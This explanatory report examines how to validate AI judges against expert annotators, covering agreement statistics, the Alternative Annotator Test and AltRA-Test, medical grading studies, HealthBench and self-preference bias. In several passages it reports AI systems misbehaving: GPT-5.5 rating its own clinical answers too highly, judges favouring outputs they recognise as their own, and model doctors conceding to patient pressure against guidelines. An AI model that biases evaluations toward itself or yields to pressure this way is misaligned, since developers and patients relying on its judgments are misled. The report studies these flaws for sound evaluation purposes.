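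Ties make a bigger difference. On MT-Bench, the chat comparisons behind the 80% figure, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement among three evenly used labels (A, B and tie), but a chance rate of one-third would bring 85% down only to a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest, because the raw figure excludes every comparison that the human labeller called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If a fifth of human labels are ties and the judge never declares one, 85% agreement on the other pairs becomes 68% overall. Chance agreement is then 40% and kappa is 0.47, which is within the range the team found. A published agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

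A judge's kappa, like its raw agreement, has to be compared with a human reference level. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three annotators and 54 AI judges score 1,994 answers against reference answers. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801. The team then added each judge to the group of annotators and compared its average kappa with theirs. Twenty-three judges were within one standard deviation of the human average. Another four were above that range, and the team called them "super-consistent".

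Han and colleagues offer two explanations for super-consistent judges. They may find the right answer more reliably than any one person, or they may ignore subtleties that lead people to disagree. The agreement formula allows both, because a judge can beat the human reference level of 0.801 by being more accurate than the experts or by always giving the most common opinion. The effect was also tiny, since the four judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, and a standard deviation from three pairs of people is a very rough measure. The human level is also unsuitable as a target for preference labels, because agreement is much easier when there is a reference answer.

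### The Alternative Annotator Test

Even with a human reference level, a developer must decide how far below it a judge may fall, and how sure to be that it hasn't fallen further. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn these questions into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. The test needs at least three human annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items.

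The developer first leaves out one annotator and treats the others as the standard. For each item, the developer calculates what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the omitted annotator. The judge or the omitted annotator gets a point for having the higher share, and both get one if the shares are equal. For numerical scores, the developer compares their distances from the others' scores instead.

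Suppose three attorneys label the same pair. The first two choose A, the third chooses B, and the judge chooses A. When the third attorney is left out, the judge matches both remaining attorneys and the third attorney matches neither, so only the judge gets a point. When the first attorney is left out, the judge and the first attorney each match one of the remaining two, so both get a point.

Over all the items, the judge ends up with a share of points $\rho^f$ and the annotator with a share $\rho^h$. The judge beats that annotator if the data show, at the usual 5% significance level, that

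$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that on 100 pairs the judge gets a point 76 times and the annotator 80 times. The judge was then strictly closer to the other annotators on 20 pairs, the annotator was closer on 24, and they tied on 56. The annotator's average lead is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.067. With the expert margin of 0.2, the lead is 0.16 inside the limit, or 2.4 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.009, so the judge would beat an expert. With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, the lead is only 0.06 inside the limit and the p-value is about 0.18, so the same data would not show that the judge beats a crowd worker.

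The developer repeats this for every annotator. Each additional comparison gives the judge another chance to win by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of false wins below 5%. With three annotators, two wins count if both p-values are below about 0.018, and three count if all are below about 0.027. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, or two in a panel of three.

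Expert labels cost more, so on a cost-benefit view it makes sense to set a larger margin for experts, which lets the judge fall further short of them. But this also makes the test easiest in the fields where mistakes tend to matter most. A developer collecting medical labels could reasonably use 0.1 for physicians too. The team suggests requiring the judge to win against more than half of the annotators when the stakes are high, and using a margin below 0.1 when the annotators agree poorly with each other.

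Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On MT-Bench, which they count as expert-labelled, none of the six models beat any annotator when given a basic prompt, even with the 0.2 margin. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of those comparisons. But the dataset had only 120 comparisons with about two labels each, so "the remaining annotators" were often one person, and the failures may partly reflect a lack of data.

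The models' results also differed between parts of the same task. When they rated images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour but struggled with features of shape, such as asymmetry. When they rated emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity and failed on four of the other nine criteria. Both results support validating a judge separately for each criterion.

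A developer with access to only one expert can use a variant of the test, which compares the judge with each of several recruited non-experts to see which comes closer to the expert's labels. A pass suggests that the judge imitates the expert better than those people do. It doesn't show how the judge compares with a second expert, and Calderon and colleagues warn that weak non-experts make almost any judge look good.

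### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the judge with named individuals, so each person has to label a fair number of the same items as the others. Expert panels often can't provide this overlap. The attorneys in the study by Yang and colleagues, for example, almost never judged the same pair of outputs. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for panels in which different people label different items. It still needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from any members of the panel.

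The test simulates many panels from the data. Each round samples items with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. For each sampled item, it draws three human labels at random, then forms a second panel by replacing one of the three with the judge's label. It then calculates alpha for the human panel ($R_h$) and the mixed panel ($R_m$). The judge passes if $R_m$ plus a margin is greater than $R_h$ in at least 95% of several hundred rounds.

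The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h)$$

The constant $c$ is 0.1 by default, $k$ is the panel size, and $k_c = 3$ is the panel size for which the team set $c$. With panels of three, the judge may therefore increase disagreement by up to 10%.

For example, the human alpha in MultiPref, a set of preference labels on a five-point scale, is 0.28. The margin is therefore $0.1 \times (1 - 0.28) = 0.072$, and the mixed panel's alpha may fall no lower than about 0.21. The mixed panel's alpha averaged 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the third member, 0.24 with GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.14 with the small model Gemma-3-4B. The average with Gemma-3-4B is well below the limit. The average with GPT-5.6 Terra is above it, but to pass, the panel's alpha has to stay above the limit in 95% of the rounds.

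These figures understate the differences between judges, because one of the three pairings in a mixed panel is between two people. If the judge uses each label about as often as the people do, the mixed alpha is one-third human–human agreement and two-thirds judge–human agreement. A judge can then meet the limit of 0.21 with judge–human agreement as low as 0.17, compared with 0.28 between people. By the same calculation, judge–human agreement is about 0.36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B.

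Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the right labels and could make the judge more or less accurate than the people. With 200 items and four possible labels, judges that were more accurate than the people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate judges passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate judges passed 88% of the time.

Judges are harder to test on plain A-or-B preference labels. With 200 items, better judges passed 82% of the time. The earlier budget of 300 labels, three for each of 100 items, is therefore a bare minimum for this kind of test, and twice that would be safer.

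The team then ran the test on 20 real datasets with 18 models. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%. Judges that passed with 300 items usually needed only about 100.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments or the severity of hate speech. *Reliability without Validity* provides similar evidence. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but came 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect correctness. A good result on a public benchmark is therefore a weak reason for developers to skip testing a judge on their own items.

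The figure of 95 is probably too high, because trying five prompts on the same items gives a judge five chances to pass, and some judges will pass by luck. A developer should choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another. None of the 20 datasets covers legal or medical work, so the pass rates are a poor guide to how often a judge could replace a lawyer or a doctor.

The two tests also disagree fairly often. On the datasets that suit both, they gave different verdicts in 26 of 94 cases. In a set of texts labelled for irony, nine judges passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Treating either verdict as final would be unwise when results are that close to the passing threshold.

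### When the experts barely agree

The margin in AltRA-Test widens as human agreement falls, and it can become wide enough for a useless judge to pass. In the simulations, a judge that labeled at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in most runs when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

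This rules out a lot of preference data. Five of the 20 real datasets had a human alpha below 0.2, and four of those five were preference labels for generated images, web pages, speech or video. The fifth was a set of speech-quality ratings with a human alpha of 0.05, and all seven models passed on it with their best prompt. The 95 passes include passes like these, which only show that the judge's labels are about as inconsistent as the human annotators' labels.

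Expert panels can also have low agreement. The AI safety researchers in the TASTE study agreed on 53% of pairs before discussion, a kappa of roughly 0.06 if chance agreement is 50%. AltRA-Test would have been close to meaningless on those labels. The 77% agreement on the final, filtered pairs corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54, which is high enough, but passing the test there would only show that a judge can replace a panel member on clear-cut pairs. A panel with a kappa below 0.2 needs better instructions, more time or narrower expertise before a judge is tested against it.

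### What a pass does not show

In one dataset, CIFAR-10H, many people labelled small photographs whose true content (a cat, a lorry and so on) is known, so the test's results can be checked against the correct answers. The average person was right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of these passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

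This is encouraging, but it is close to the easiest possible case. People rarely mistake a cat for a lorry, and when they do, others don't usually make the same mistake, so agreement with the group is a good sign of accuracy. Experts are more likely to share a mistake. In the peanut example, a judge that followed the same guidelines as the paediatricians would have agreed with them and passed, while a judge that preferred the answer stating that evidence was lacking would have disagreed with them on every such question.

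Suppose all the experts share an outdated belief that makes them wrong on 20% of pairs, and each is independently right 90% of the time on the rest. Two experts then agree on about 86% of pairs, but a judge that is always right agrees with an expert on only 72%, so it would fail AltRA-Test by a wide margin. A judge with the same outdated belief and the same 90% accuracy elsewhere would agree with each expert about 86% of the time and should pass, given enough items.

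The Alternative Annotator Test has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues show that, for labels such as A and B, the best possible judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. Under that standard, a judge can't improve on the panel by being right when most of its members are wrong.

Omar and colleagues simulated a bias shared by the people and the judge, and less accurate judges still passed only 2% of the time. When only the people had the bias, the share of better judges that passed fell from 98% in the basic simulation to 91%. These results offer limited reassurance because the simulated people chose a particular wrong answer in only about half of the cases where they erred, so most of the panel was usually still right. In the paediatricians' case, most of the panel was wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect errors that the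 judge shares with the people. Detecting those errors takes evidence from outside the panel, such as later outcomes or a fresh review of the items on which the judge and panel disagree.

A pass also doesn't show that the judge can replace the whole panel, because AltRA-Test replaces only one label in three, and the other two still come from people who can outvote the judge. If a developer replaces all three with the same judge, the labels will be very consistent, but nobody will be left to outvote its mistakes, and the gain in accuracy from pooling several opinions will be lost.

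A good judge can also fail the test. One of the nine accurate combinations on CIFAR-10H did, and many good judges will fail when there are few items. Before rejecting a judge, the developer should check how far it fell short, because a small shortfall may disappear with another hundred items.

### When more than one label is reasonable

Both tests treat the annotators' shared judgment as the thing to preserve, which may be a mistake for many items. Experts can disagree because they weigh qualities such as novelty differently, as some of the TASTE researchers did. In a 2025 paper on validating AI judges, Luke Guerdan and co-workers use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items where more than one rating can be correct. If the developer reduces such an item to a single majority label, the judge gets full credit for siding with the majority and none for a different rating, even if a third of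 the experts chose it.

Keeping every expert's label, as both tests do, helps only a little. Suppose that 70% of experts favour thoroughness in a treatment plan and 30% favour brevity, and that their labels on a set of pairs depend only on this preference. Two randomly chosen experts agree $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. A judge that always favours thoroughness agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. It therefore raises the panel's agreement and passes easily, although it never gives the answer that 30% of experts would give.

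Whether it matters that a judge always follows the majority depends on what the labels are for. A hospital that wants one house style may be happy with such a judge. But a developer training a model for all kinds of doctors would lose information about what the minority wants, and the reward model would learn that thoroughness is always better.

Omar and colleagues propose two variants for cases where the minority's views matter. The first is to run the test separately within each group of annotators. They tried this on 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four judges passed with the whole pool of annotators, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators.

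Those two failures are weak evidence of a real mismatch, because both were narrow and running 13 tests makes it more likely that a judge will fail some by chance. The idea still suits expert panels well. A developer could separate surgeons from physicians, or lawyers who represent employers from those who represent employees. The main obstacle is the cost of labels. Each group needs at least three per item, so two groups of specialists need six.

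The second variant fails a judge that makes the panel agree either too much or too little. Jiaman He and co-workers proposed a similar test, the Statistical Turing Test, in 2025. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the judge replaces each annotator in turn and passes only if the mixed panels' agreement is statistically equivalent, within a set tolerance, to the human panel's. The test requires two separate groups of people to label the same items, and He and co-workers did not recommend a value for the tolerance.

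Tests of equivalence need far more data. In simulations of the AltRA-Test variant, a judge exactly as accurate as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% of the time with 300. Few expert panels will label that many items three times each. Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other is also a crude sign that a judge represents everyone's views. In the treatment-plan example, a judge that chose thoroughness on a random 70% of pairs would agree with people exactly that often, but its choices would be unrelated to the reasons some doctors prefer brevity.

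A more direct approach would be to ask the judge what share of experts would prefer each output and compare its answer with the actual split. Omar and colleagues leave this kind of test to future work. It would need more than three experts per item, because three people can split only 3–0 or 2–1, which makes it hard to tell whether the true division is 70–30 or 90–10. But a developer could use the resulting labels directly, since reward models can learn from fractional labels.

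## What comparisons of AI judges with specialists have found

Published comparisons of AI judges with specialists vary widely in their results. In one medical study from 2026, a leading model's ranking of four AI systems was further from the physicians' ranking than a random order would be on average. In another, three older and cheaper models voting together disagreed with a physician on only two of 95 conversations. The weaker models did better, so model strength can't explain the gap. Differences in what the judges had to decide explain much more of it.

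### Ranking four clinical AI systems

Feng and colleagues compared AI judges with physicians working in each question's specialty. Their main set has 620 questions, across 30 specialties, that physicians sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. The 149 physicians in the comparison judged 1,156 pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which system wrote which answer. They typically took about two minutes per comparison. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

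Physicians who saw the same pair agreed with each other 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. Feng and colleagues counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point of each other on the five-point scale, such as "about equal" and "A is somewhat better". Much of that agreement could arise by chance. If two physicians rated at random, calling 40% of pairs equal and choosing "somewhat better" 20% of the time and "much better" 10% of the time in each direction, they would agree by this definition 66% of the time. Weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and only 0.09 for verifiability. Two specialists often disagreed about a particular pair, so the study's conclusions depend on pooling ratings from many specialists.

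To compare the judges with the physicians, the team ranked the four systems on each criterion and calculated Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so the five criteria make 30. If there were no ties, the average correlations convert directly into counts:

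| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| Random order, on average | 0 | 15 |

The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five criteria, and a judge that does the same agrees with them on at least 15 of the 30 pairs. The judges generally did rank it first. If Gemini 3.1 Pro always did, it agreed with the physicians on only 7 of the other 15 pairs, about as many as guessing would give. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with them on 4. GPT-5.5 and the jury agreed with the physicians on fewer than 15 pairs in total, so neither can have ranked OpenEvidence first on every criterion.

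Some of the mismatches mean very little. On accuracy, the physicians' win differences were −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the two systems may not actually differ. Reversing them would still lower a judge's tau on accuracy by 0.33. With only four systems to rank, a few near-ties like this can change the correlation a lot.

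Agreement between two subgroups of physicians gives a rough human reference level for rankings. Physicians with an OpenEvidence account and physicians without one put 25 of the 30 pairs in the same order, an average tau of 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fairly close to that level of agreement with physicians, while GPT-5.5 fell far short. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the physicians also saw the answers' citations, which the judges never saw.

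GPT-5.5 did so badly as a judge largely because it rated its own answers much higher than the physicians did, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. The physicians had ranked it last on all five criteria, and moving the last system to first place reverses three of the six pairs. Feng and colleagues describe this as self-preference, which is plausible, but length may also have contributed. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy win difference was about 2 points when its answer was longer and −23 when it was shorter. A judge that gave less weight to length than the physicians did would therefore also have ranked GPT-5.5 higher. Separating the two explanations requires a test that holds quality constant.

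The jury did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8 alone. One strongly biased member may spoil a small jury's results, particularly if the developer averages scores and that member gives extreme ones.

OpenEvidence's part in the study is an obvious concern, because the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the main set of questions, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. None of the study's authors is affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and they may differ from the rest. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool's win difference on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others. It was 14.1 on a separate set of 187 questions that did not come from the company's users.

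These problems weaken the claim that OpenEvidence is the best tool more than they weaken the comparison with judges. Habit can't fully explain OpenEvidence's lead, because physicians without accounts and most of the judges also preferred it. But physicians' rankings can differ between studies. Feng and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which twelve physicians from one institution scored answers one at a time, and general-purpose tools scored higher than OpenEvidence. That study used different questions and different physicians, and a judge would have had to reverse its ranking to match both panels.

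The judges might also have done better with a more specific prompt or more reasoning. They used one general prompt with thinking set to "minimal", although more reasoning had helped the strongest judge in the TASTE study. The results are good evidence against using an untested judge to rank similar clinical systems, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully prepared judge could do.

### Choosing the better of two answers

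An AI judge can produce a good ranking from mediocre labels, because a ranking pools hundreds of judgments. Someone collecting labels for training needs to know how often the judge and a specialist choose the same answer.

In a 2024 study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with dietitians and clinical psychologists less often than the specialists agreed with each other. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field. Its agreement rates with and without that instruction are all multiples of four, as they would be if the team counted one verdict for each of the 25 questions in a field. If so, the instruction changed the result on only one question per field, which is too little to recommend using it.

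In a follow-up with ten lay people per field, GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, more often than it agreed with the specialists. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers tune models mainly on lay people's preferences, so the models favor what lay people notice. One psychologist, for example, called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. A lay reader might find the same answer helpfully direct. If the percentages are counts out of 25 questions per field, GPT-4 matched the lay people on 40 of 50 questions and the specialists on 31, which is only suggestive evidence of a difference.

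Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, report better results with a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B. They used comparisons from a platform where clinicians write short patient cases, often with a trap, and compare two models' answers. The judge was shown each pair in both orders and was allowed to call a tie. Its kappa with the clinicians was 0.583 on 576 pairs and 0.715 on the 495 pairs without ties. The second figure corresponds to about 86% raw agreement if each answer wins half the time.

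That 86% is hard to compare with GPT-4's 68% because the team kept only pairs that at least two clinicians had reviewed and on which every reviewer gave the same verdict. Like the filtering in the TASTE study, this removes most of the close pairs. It also leaves no meaningful human agreement rate to use as a baseline, since the clinicians agree on 100% of the remaining pairs by construction.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also asked the judge about five separate criteria. On four of them its kappa with the clinicians was between 0.574 and 0.606. On safety it was only 0.311, but the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.306, so by the human reference level the judge did as well as a clinician. Agreement this low makes a single safety label from either source weak evidence about which answer is safer. A developer who cares about safety would probably learn more by asking about specific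 dangers, such as a wrong dose or a missed emergency.

### Marking answers against a rubric

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses many specific judgments instead of one overall choice. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as whether the answer includes advice to call an ambulance. An AI grader judges whether the model's answer meets each criterion, and the answer gains or loses points accordingly. The benchmark's meta-evaluation compares the grader's judgments with those of physicians.

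Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks, which 186 physicians had given in 29,511 cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one answer. HealthBench measures agreement with macro F1. For each label,

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the times the grader used the label and the physician did too, $FP$ the times only the grader used it, and $FN$ the times only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always answering "met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as the grader. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader therefore matched physicians about as well as they matched one another.

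The physicians' disagreement limits how high any grader can score. They split on 22.5% of cases, and any mark the grader gives in those cases contradicts at least one physician. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and 94% of cases had exactly two physicians. If every case had two, then out of 1,000 cases, both would say "met" in about 658 and "not met" in about 117, and they would split in 225.

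Scoring one physician against the other then gives an F1 of 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", an average of 0.68. Even an ideal grader that matched every unanimous verdict and answered "not met" whenever the physicians split would get 0.92 and 0.80, an average of 0.86, which is well short of 1.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's 0.709 mostly reflects this disagreement rather than a weakness of the model. The calculation only partly supports this. GPT-4.1 does slightly better than a second physician would, but its score is still well below 0.86. Some of that gap probably can't be closed, because two physicians occasionally make the same mistake, and a good grader would then disagree with both. If every disagreement between two physicians were a random mistake by one of them, a grader that always knew the right answer would score about 0.78, which is still higher than GPT-4.1's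 score.

This limit applies to the grader. The model that wrote the answers could still get full marks on HealthBench if the grader found every criterion met. Disagreement between physicians makes that model's score less certain, because on more than a fifth of the criteria that physicians checked, another physician would have awarded the points differently. A small lead on the benchmark could therefore depend on whose standards the grader follows.

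Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of the disagreement. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians split 28.0% of the time when the conversation left out relevant information or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. The rate was almost the same, at 13.4%, when the medicine itself was uncertain.

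Adding a patient's missing details to a case before experts label it should improve their agreement, which makes it easier to test an AI judge. The gain may be modest, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, which nobody could measure because no physician marked the same case twice.

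In Japan, AI graders appeared to do better than physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to the Japanese health system, and two physicians independently marked the answers. Nine AI graders had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851, while the physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

However, the comparison favored the graders, because the team compared them with labels settled by a further review but compared each physician with the other's unreviewed labels. Two physicians who are each right 86% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on about 76% of items. Such physicians would match the settled labels about 86% of the time, so the best grader may be no better than a typical physician, which would still be a good result because the grader costs far less.

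A grader can also correctly apply a bad criterion. One of the original conversations, about chest pain, came from Brazil, and its translated criteria required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 rightly told a Japanese user to call 119 and scored 0.51. The same answer scored 0.84 after physicians adapted the criteria to Japan. Hisada and colleagues also found errors in the original rubrics, including one that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. High agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion is no evidence that the criterion is right, so experts still have to check the rubric when a model does the grading.

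These errors barely changed the ranking of the 18 models tested (tau = 0.817 between the translated and adapted versions). Those models ranged from small open ones to the strongest commercial ones, and large differences in ability still show when many marks are wrong. The four systems in the study by Feng and colleagues were much closer in ability.

### Narrow questions and questions of degree

AI judges and specialists agreed most on a question that a reader can usually answer by pointing to a sentence. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while a simulated patient pressed for a CT scan, antibiotics or opioids against clinical guidelines. After ten exchanges, three AI judges voted on whether the doctor had agreed to the request. Two physicians independently labelled 95 of the conversations.

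On this question, kappa was 0.957 between the judges' majority verdict and one physician, 0.936 between the verdict and the other physician, and 0.936 between the two physicians. Those figures correspond to two or three disagreements in 95 conversations. The judges were GPT-4o mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which was a leading model by late 2026.

The same judges agreed less with the physicians about how the doctor refused. On whether the refusal was appropriate, with a proper explanation or an alternative treatment, the judges' kappas with the two physicians were 0.874 and 0.771, compared with 0.895 between the physicians. The physicians also labelled 5.3% and 10.5% of conversations as ones where the doctor avoided the request without answering it. The judges' majority never chose this label. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 7.4% of conversations, but the other two judges outvoted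 it every time. A developer who read only the headline kappa would not know that the panel missed every evasive answer.

Yes-or-no questions can also be hard to judge. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations. The judges had to decide whether a model replied appropriately, for example by asking for more information or avoiding a confident conclusion. Unlike Peng and colleagues' main question, this one requires a view on how much caution is enough.

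Four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. Kappa was 0.47 between the two clinicians and ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 between the judges and the clinicians. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. These results therefore don't establish that AI judges are more lenient than clinicians in general.

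Even among the 31 replies that all four AI judges accepted, the stricter clinician rejected 8. One would expect this if the judges share a tolerance for overconfident answers.

The study is small, and the 50 replies came from only 33 prompts. The automatic cuts ended mid-word in 24 of those prompts, and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks where clinical caution hardly matters. Afrasyab, a physician and the study's only author, also labelled the replies and checked the cuts. On the 28 replies where Afrasyab found that clinically relevant information was missing, the gap between the judges and the majority of the three human raters grew from 21 to 29 points. So the badly cut prompts probably don't explain the leniency, although someone without a stake in the result should repeat the check.

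### Judges, specialists and lay raters

When specialists are too expensive, many developers use crowd workers. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared labels from specialists, crowd workers and AI judges on replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. The raters looked for specific behaviours, which the team grouped into soothing the person, offering another view of the situation, and endorsing the person's own view of it. Endorsing the person's view can sound supportive while reinforcing an unfair judgement of someone else.

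Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 replies. The table gives weighted kappas.

| Behaviour | Between the two experts | AI judges with the experts' average | Lay raters' average with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.67 and 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Offering another view | 0.69 | 0.71 and 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing the person's view | 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.65 | 0.41 |

Chi and colleagues warn against taking the judges' apparent lead over the experts on endorsement at face value. An average of two ratings contains less random error than one rating, so it is easier to agree with. The comparison with lay raters is fairer because both columns use the same average. There, the judges were closer to the experts than the lay raters were on all three behaviours.

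The lay raters also missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had identified. They rated replies in the style of a friend and of a therapist as about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorsed the person's view more often. For behaviour like this, a developer who replaced an AI judge with crowd workers could get labels further from expert opinion. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison used only two experts and 60 replies.

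Szymanski and colleagues found the reverse in 2024, when GPT-4 was closer to lay people than to specialists. Better models may partly explain the change, but the instructions also differed. Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was better overall, so each rater could apply their own standards. Chi and colleagues defined each behaviour and described each level of severity, so the judges had to infer less about the experts' priorities. Nobody has yet tested old and new judges with both kinds of instruction, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

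### Results by type of task

The studies use different measures, and some filtered their items or averaged their experts' labels, so each judge's figure is best compared with the expert figure in the same row. Judges tend to come closest to the expert figures when the question is specific and the answer is visible in the text.

| Task | Study and question | Experts with each other | Judges with experts |
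|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow criterion | Peng and colleagues: did the doctor give in? | Kappa 0.936 | Kappa 0.936 and 0.957 |
| Yes-or-no question of degree | Afrasyab: was the reply cautious enough? | Kappa 0.47 | Kappa 0.26 to 0.55 |
| Rubric item | Borgohain and Mariathas: did the answer meet the HealthBench criterion? | Macro F1 0.57 to 0.73, by theme | Macro F1 0.709 |
| Rubric item | Hisada and colleagues: did the answer meet the Japanese criterion? | F1 0.756 | F1 0.795 to 0.851, against reviewed labels |
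| Rubric item | Chi and colleagues: how strongly does the reply soothe, reframe or endorse? | Kappa 0.40 to 0.80 | Kappa 0.63 to 0.72, against the experts' average |
| Overall preference | Szymanski and colleagues: which answer is better? | 75% and 72% | 68% and 64%, with the expert instruction |
| Overall preference | Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues: which answer is better? | Unanimous by selection | Kappa 0.583 |
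| Ranking of systems | Feng and colleagues: in what order do four systems come? | Tau about 0.67, calculated from two subgroups | Tau −0.200 to 0.467 |

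## Checking an AI judge for self-preference and other systematic errors

An AI judge often compares its own outputs with those of other models, as GPT-5.5 did in the study of clinical answers by Feng and colleagues. The judge shows self-preference if it favours its own outputs more than their quality warrants, and family preference if it does the same for models from its own developer or model line. Counting how often a judge picks its own outputs can't establish self-preference, because a strong model's outputs may be better.

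Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 500 questions and picks its own 70% of the time. Independent raters, who don't know which model wrote which answer, pick the judge's answers 62% of the time. If the raters are a fair measure of quality, self-preference accounts for at most the 8-point gap. The gap may have another cause, such as the judge liking long answers more than the raters do. It may also be partly chance. If the judge picks its own answer and the raters pick the other model's on 20% of pairs, and the reverse happens on 12%, the margin of error on the gap is about 5 points with 500 pairs and 11 points with 100.

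A judge can also pick its own answers more than half the time and still underrate them. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B compare its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, while a group of three other models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time.

A developer without independent raters can still have two models judge the same pairs, each containing one output from each model. If one model gives itself 60% of the wins and the other gives itself 55%, the total is 115%, so at least one is overrating itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found totals above 100% for every pairing of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The check is easy to run, but it doesn't show which model is overrating itself.

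### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery's team investigated whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their accuracy. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between accuracy and preference. The team acknowledges that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

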